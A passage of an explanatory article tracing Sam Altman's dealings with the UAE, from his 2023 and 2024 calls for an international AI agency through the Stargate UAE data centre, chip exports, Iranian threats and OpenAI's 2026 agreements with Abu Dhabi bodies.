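In 2023 Altman said he hoped his hosts would play a part, but he offered them no specific role. He gave more detail at the Dubai summit on 13 February 2024, in conversation with Al Olama. Combs reported him as saying that the agency could decide what "auditing and safety measures" should be in place before anyone deploys a superintelligence. He again thought the UAE could lead the discussions, and this time he suggested starting with a one-day conference where world leaders would work on the problem (Gokulan (2024), in *WGS 2024*, gives the fullest account). Al Olama answered, "Consider it done; we will do it," according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai* (2024).

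Altman also suggested that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out new products under supervision before the permanent rules exist. He said it was hard to get the rules right "in a vacuum", and that he would rather give people the technology in a "contained way" and see what went wrong (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). Al Olama eagerly backed the idea, telling Bloomberg two days later that it was "something we are going to push for" (World Governments Summit, *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*).

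A sandbox would bring new products to the UAE early. A country that gained from them might be a poor judge if it also hosted a watchdog, which would have to be able to refuse them. Al Olama's views leaned towards the sandbox by then. Hetzner (2023) reported in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* that in November 2023 he had warned governments against overregulating AI, comparing the danger to the calligraphers who kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years. That warning fits with his call for a global coalition only if the coalition was to police the most dangerous systems and leave the rest alone, which was also OpenAI's position.

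Warner, now writing for another publication, reported that the UAE was well placed to lead "the formation of a global AI watchdog". Other reporters heard Altman describe a smaller role, leading the discussions. Warner also noted that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip-making and was reportedly courting the UAE as an investor. Al Olama joked on stage that he was looking for $7 trillion himself. Altman had a strong reason to please the UAE government, and the role he described required nothing of OpenAI, though he may have believed all of his praise.

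### After the summit

Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he testified to the Senate again. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune described the testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023, when he had proposed the licensing agency. He was talking about American rules, and somebody can want light rules at home and still favour an international agency for superintelligence. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because Belfield's agency would harmonise and check national systems of regulation, and could do little if the country with the leading companies did not build one.

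Governments took some smaller steps. Several set up AI safety institutes to test new models, and the institutes formed an international network that Belfield saw as the beginning of an agency. His list of its members includes Singapore and South Korea but not the UAE. A French government commission proposed a World AI Organisation with binding standards. States agreed a Global Digital Compact at the United Nations in September 2024, and Belfield expected the UN to then take on some of the reporting on the science of AI, much as the climate panel does for climate science. Neither testing models nor writing reports includes a right to enter data centres, and Belfield left trial inspections to the last of his five phases.

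In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* still discussed the "IAEA for AI" as a set of proposals. It warned that they would copy the nuclear agency's form without its basis in knowledge unless somebody found a way to verify what AI systems can do.

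## From the 2023 visit to Stargate UAE

The international agency is still only a proposal, but OpenAI's business with Abu Dhabi has grown quickly. On 18 October, just over four months after Altman's visit, G42 (2023) announced a partnership with OpenAI to build products on its models for finance, energy, healthcare and public services in the UAE and the wider region. G42 also planned to reserve some of its computing capacity to run OpenAI's models locally, according to OMGFIN. Verdict reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

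At least one journalist connected the deal with Altman's visit straight away. *G42 and OpenAI launch regional partnership* (Hancock, 2023) credited him with saying that the region could play a "central role in AI". This looks like his June remark with the "global conversation" left out.

In 2024 Altman reportedly sought larger sums from the UAE for chip-making, but the documented Emirati money went into OpenAI itself. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-linked AI investment fund, joined a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI named it as one of the first equity funders of Stargate, its programme of giant data centres in the United States. MGX then co-led the March 2026 round, which raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026). The round was a Silicon Valley record, though MGX, as a co-leader, may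 have supplied only a small part of it. MGX has also invested in OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI.

### The deal of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for the UAE-US AI Campus, a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centres. Altman was among the technology executives who accompanied Trump around the Gulf, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. On 22 May, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco said they would build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus (mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, 2025). OpenAI's part is a fifth of the campus's planned capacity, and the UAE was still looking for tenants for the rest (IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*).

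The official reason for the location, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), is that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so American companies could serve them with little delay. According to the same document, the campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Power may matter more than distance, since being closer to users in India or Africa reduces delay only slightly. But supplying enough of it will be difficult even for the UAE, because at full capacity the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

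Khazna, G42's data centre company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems and Cisco supplies the security and networking, according to Zaman (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder and CEO Sam Altman praises UAE collaboration*. The financing is less clear. The Commerce Department said that G42 would lead a consortium with US partners to "build and invest in" AI infrastructure, and G42 (2025) describes the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI". These statements suggest that G42 and its co-investors finance the construction and OpenAI pays to use the cluster, but neither gives the terms.

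In return for American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A much broader pledge, to invest $1.4 trillion in the US economy over ten years, has AI "at the center of it", according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. So Emirati money helps pay for OpenAI's expansion in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi.

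None of this could go ahead without export licences. The US government approved the export of advanced chips to G42 in November 2025, six months after the launch. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the chips numbered in the thousands and that the first batch had arrived (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*).

### The $30 billion and the free subscriptions

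News reports differ on what the project's $30 billion price covers. Reuters gives it as the cost of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster, while Semafor gives it as the cost of the 5-gigawatt campus. Stan (2026) summarises the Reuters report, but its headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, also applies the price to the campus.

Reuters is almost certainly right that the $30 billion buys one gigawatt, not five. OpenAI's American programme costs $500 billion for a planned 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At one gigawatt, Abu Dhabi is building at three-fifths of that price, which is believable, especially if the two totals do not cover quite the same things. At five, the price would be $6 billion per gigawatt, about an eighth of the American figure, and it is hard to see how that could cover the chips. The full campus will therefore cost far more than $30 billion.

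Another claim from the launch was that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) said that the country would "secure ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for its entire population", and many people took this to mean free subscriptions. But the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, in a post that Zaman included in the article on Altman's praise, said the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", which mentions neither Plus nor a free service.

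At the list price of $20 a month, ChatGPT Plus for more than 10 million residents would cost over $2.4 billion a year. The UAE government would probably have announced it had agreed to pay that much, and the agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 do not include subscriptions for residents. The claim is best treated as a misreading of "nationwide" unless OpenAI or the UAE government confirms it.

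### China, autocracy and "democratic" AI

The most influential objection in Washington was that China might get the chips or the use of them. Somebody could ship the chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi through a front. US regulators had already flagged the chipmaker Cerebras's ties to G42 as a possible national security concern, which delayed Cerebras's stock market listing until May 2026, according to Semafor.

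The U.S. Department of Commerce replied that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The two governments would tighten checks on customers' identities, and only large American cloud companies and approved providers could use the computing power. These terms deal fairly well with smuggling, because racks of chips missing from a known building are easy to notice. Disguised customers are harder to detect, and stopping them depends on how well the identity checks work. Al Otaiba, who as ambassador had an interest in defending the deal, called the arrangements "a gold standard" with active oversight by both governments.

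Putting strategically important computing in an autocracy is a separate worry. The state and the builder are hard to separate, since the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the company building the site, which has past links to surveillance. The American answer is that US companies will run the data centres. That should protect the systems from day to day, but the operators would have little protection in a serious dispute with a government that controls the land, the electricity and the builder. The risk depends on how much OpenAI comes to rely on the site. Its one gigawatt is a tenth of what OpenAI plans in the United States, so losing it would hurt the company but not stop it.

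OpenAI's choice of words made the politics more awkward for the company. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails". Fifteen days later it named the UAE as the first partner, and *Introducing Stargate UAE* repeated that the programme was "rooted in democratic values". Sherwood News discussed these ideals alongside the appeal of very wealthy Gulf states.

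Two OpenAI executives defended the choice. Chris Lehane, the vice president of global affairs, presented the project as a chance to develop AI within "democratic rails" (Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that "infrastructure is destiny", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the programme would help countries determine their own future in AI, when few could afford to build their own competitor.

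Kwon's argument is about the independence of states, and an autocracy can be independent. Lehane's argument works only if "democratic" means made in America and kept away from China, for which "American" would have been a more accurate word. The UAE is not democratic in the ordinary sense, in which people can criticise and replace their rulers, and hosting a data centre will not change that.

### The Iran war

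In 2026 missiles turned out to be a more immediate danger than misuse of the computing power, which had been the critics' main concern. War broke out in February, and Iran answered US and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

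In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a purported map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and which Iran had also targeted.

Reuters reported on 11 September, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single 5-gigawatt campus. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah in the north and Fujairah in the north-east have mountain ranges. The redesign also included missile and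 drone interceptors and jamming equipment. Work on Stargate UAE would continue at its existing site, with extra aerial protection.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". G42 did not deny the redesign, and its reply is compatible with the report, since the part under construction would stay. Al Otaiba had also said in May that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and would "harden what needs hardening", so a serious review probably took place. But Stan's headline that the UAE "is splitting up" the project is too definite, because Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

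The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE, were due in 2026. Al Otaiba said in May that they would come online "very soon". In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave the date as 2026, and on 17 November a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them as "supposed to be live this year". There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they were running. Capacity reported that the partners gave no date for the full gigawatt at the launch.

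### Altman's later visits

Altman praised the UAE more warmly as OpenAI's business there grew. After the launch in May 2025, he called Sheikh Tahnoun "a great supporter of OpenAI" and "a dear personal friend" (Zaman). That September he met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi and commended the country's AI vision. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gave him its first honorary doctorate (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO*, 2025). In October he spoke by video with Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, at a Dubai technology fair. He called the UAE's leadership on AI strategy "incredible", hoped it would show the world what it looks like for "a forward-thinking country to really embrace AI", and said OpenAI was "honored to be a partner" (Thomas, *Every Country Is Going To Need To Have An AI Strategy*).

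Altman planned another trip in June 2026 to meet executives from G42, MGX, the state oil company ADNOC and the sovereign investor Mubadala, but called it off. Semafor could not find out why. The war had made the visit uncertain, and that same week OpenAI disclosed filing its first papers for a stock market listing. Either could explain the decision, and there is no sign of a quarrel.

Altman did go to Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. He met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency WAM's account of them:

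- ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, through G42's subsidiary Inception42.
- Abu Dhabi's government will turn some of its rules into a form that AI can read, so that software can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot for food imports is already running.
- Mubadala will use AI to look for investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting AI in government, business and education.

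OpenAI's models will run on chips inside the UAE for both ADNOC and the permit checks. OpenAI has thus become a supplier to the emirate's government, its oil company and one of its main investment funds, as well as a tenant of a planned data centre.

In his statement for the signing, Altman said that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were setting "a bold, global standard for AI integration". WAM also reported, in Arabic, stronger praise from his appearance that day at ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's oil and gas conference. Emarat Al Youm's *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات أكثر دول العالم تطلعاً للمستقبل* (2026) says he described the UAE as the most forward-looking country in the world on AI. The Arabic is a paraphrase and no English original has been found, so "most forward-looking" can't be treated as a direct quotation. He may well have said "forward-thinking", as he had a year earlier.

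Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, interviewed Altman at the conference, and the newspaper took its headline from his remarks on human control, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026), he meant that people must keep control over AI's future as it becomes more capable. In 2023 he had told his Abu Dhabi audience much the same, that keeping humans in charge was "an active decision we can make" (The National, 2023). His later remarks sound firmer, and AI systems had changed a great deal in between. Altman told the conference audience that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics.

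The permit system is a small test of the principle. Officials make the final decision, and the software has to trace each assessment to a rule, which makes mistakes easier to find. Whether officials really stay in control will depend on how often they overrule the software.

### Was the praise courtship?

Some of the evidence fits the obvious reading of the 2023 remark, that Altman flattered a rich government and got a data centre and billions of dollars for it. Someone from a G42 company opened the forum for him, and he discussed partnerships with the finance minister the same day. G42 announced its partnership with OpenAI only four months later, and companies often negotiate for months before they announce anything. He probably had business in mind when he visited, as most chief executives would.

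Altman is much less likely to have had this business in mind. MGX did not exist until 2024, and OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025. He may already have wanted Gulf money in a general way, but he praised Israel, India and South Korea in similar terms that week, so he was either courting all of them or being polite.

The investments and the data centre also don't seem to have depended on Altman's praise. Abu Dhabi had its own reasons to invest in the leading AI companies, and MGX's stakes in Anthropic and xAI suggest that it was investing in the industry rather than rewarding Altman. Fortune reported that G42 was working with Microsoft and Cerebras as well as OpenAI by February 2024. The data centre also required Washington to agree to the campus and license the chips.

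Dates alone cannot show intent. That would take a message, a planning note or a participant's account from before 6 June 2023 showing that OpenAI was seeking a deal in Abu Dhabi and saw public praise as a way to get it. When Altman gave the praise of 2025 and 2026, he was already talking about a business partner, once on stage with G42's chief executive and once on the day of the four agreements. Readers can discount the later praise for that reason without assuming a hidden plan.
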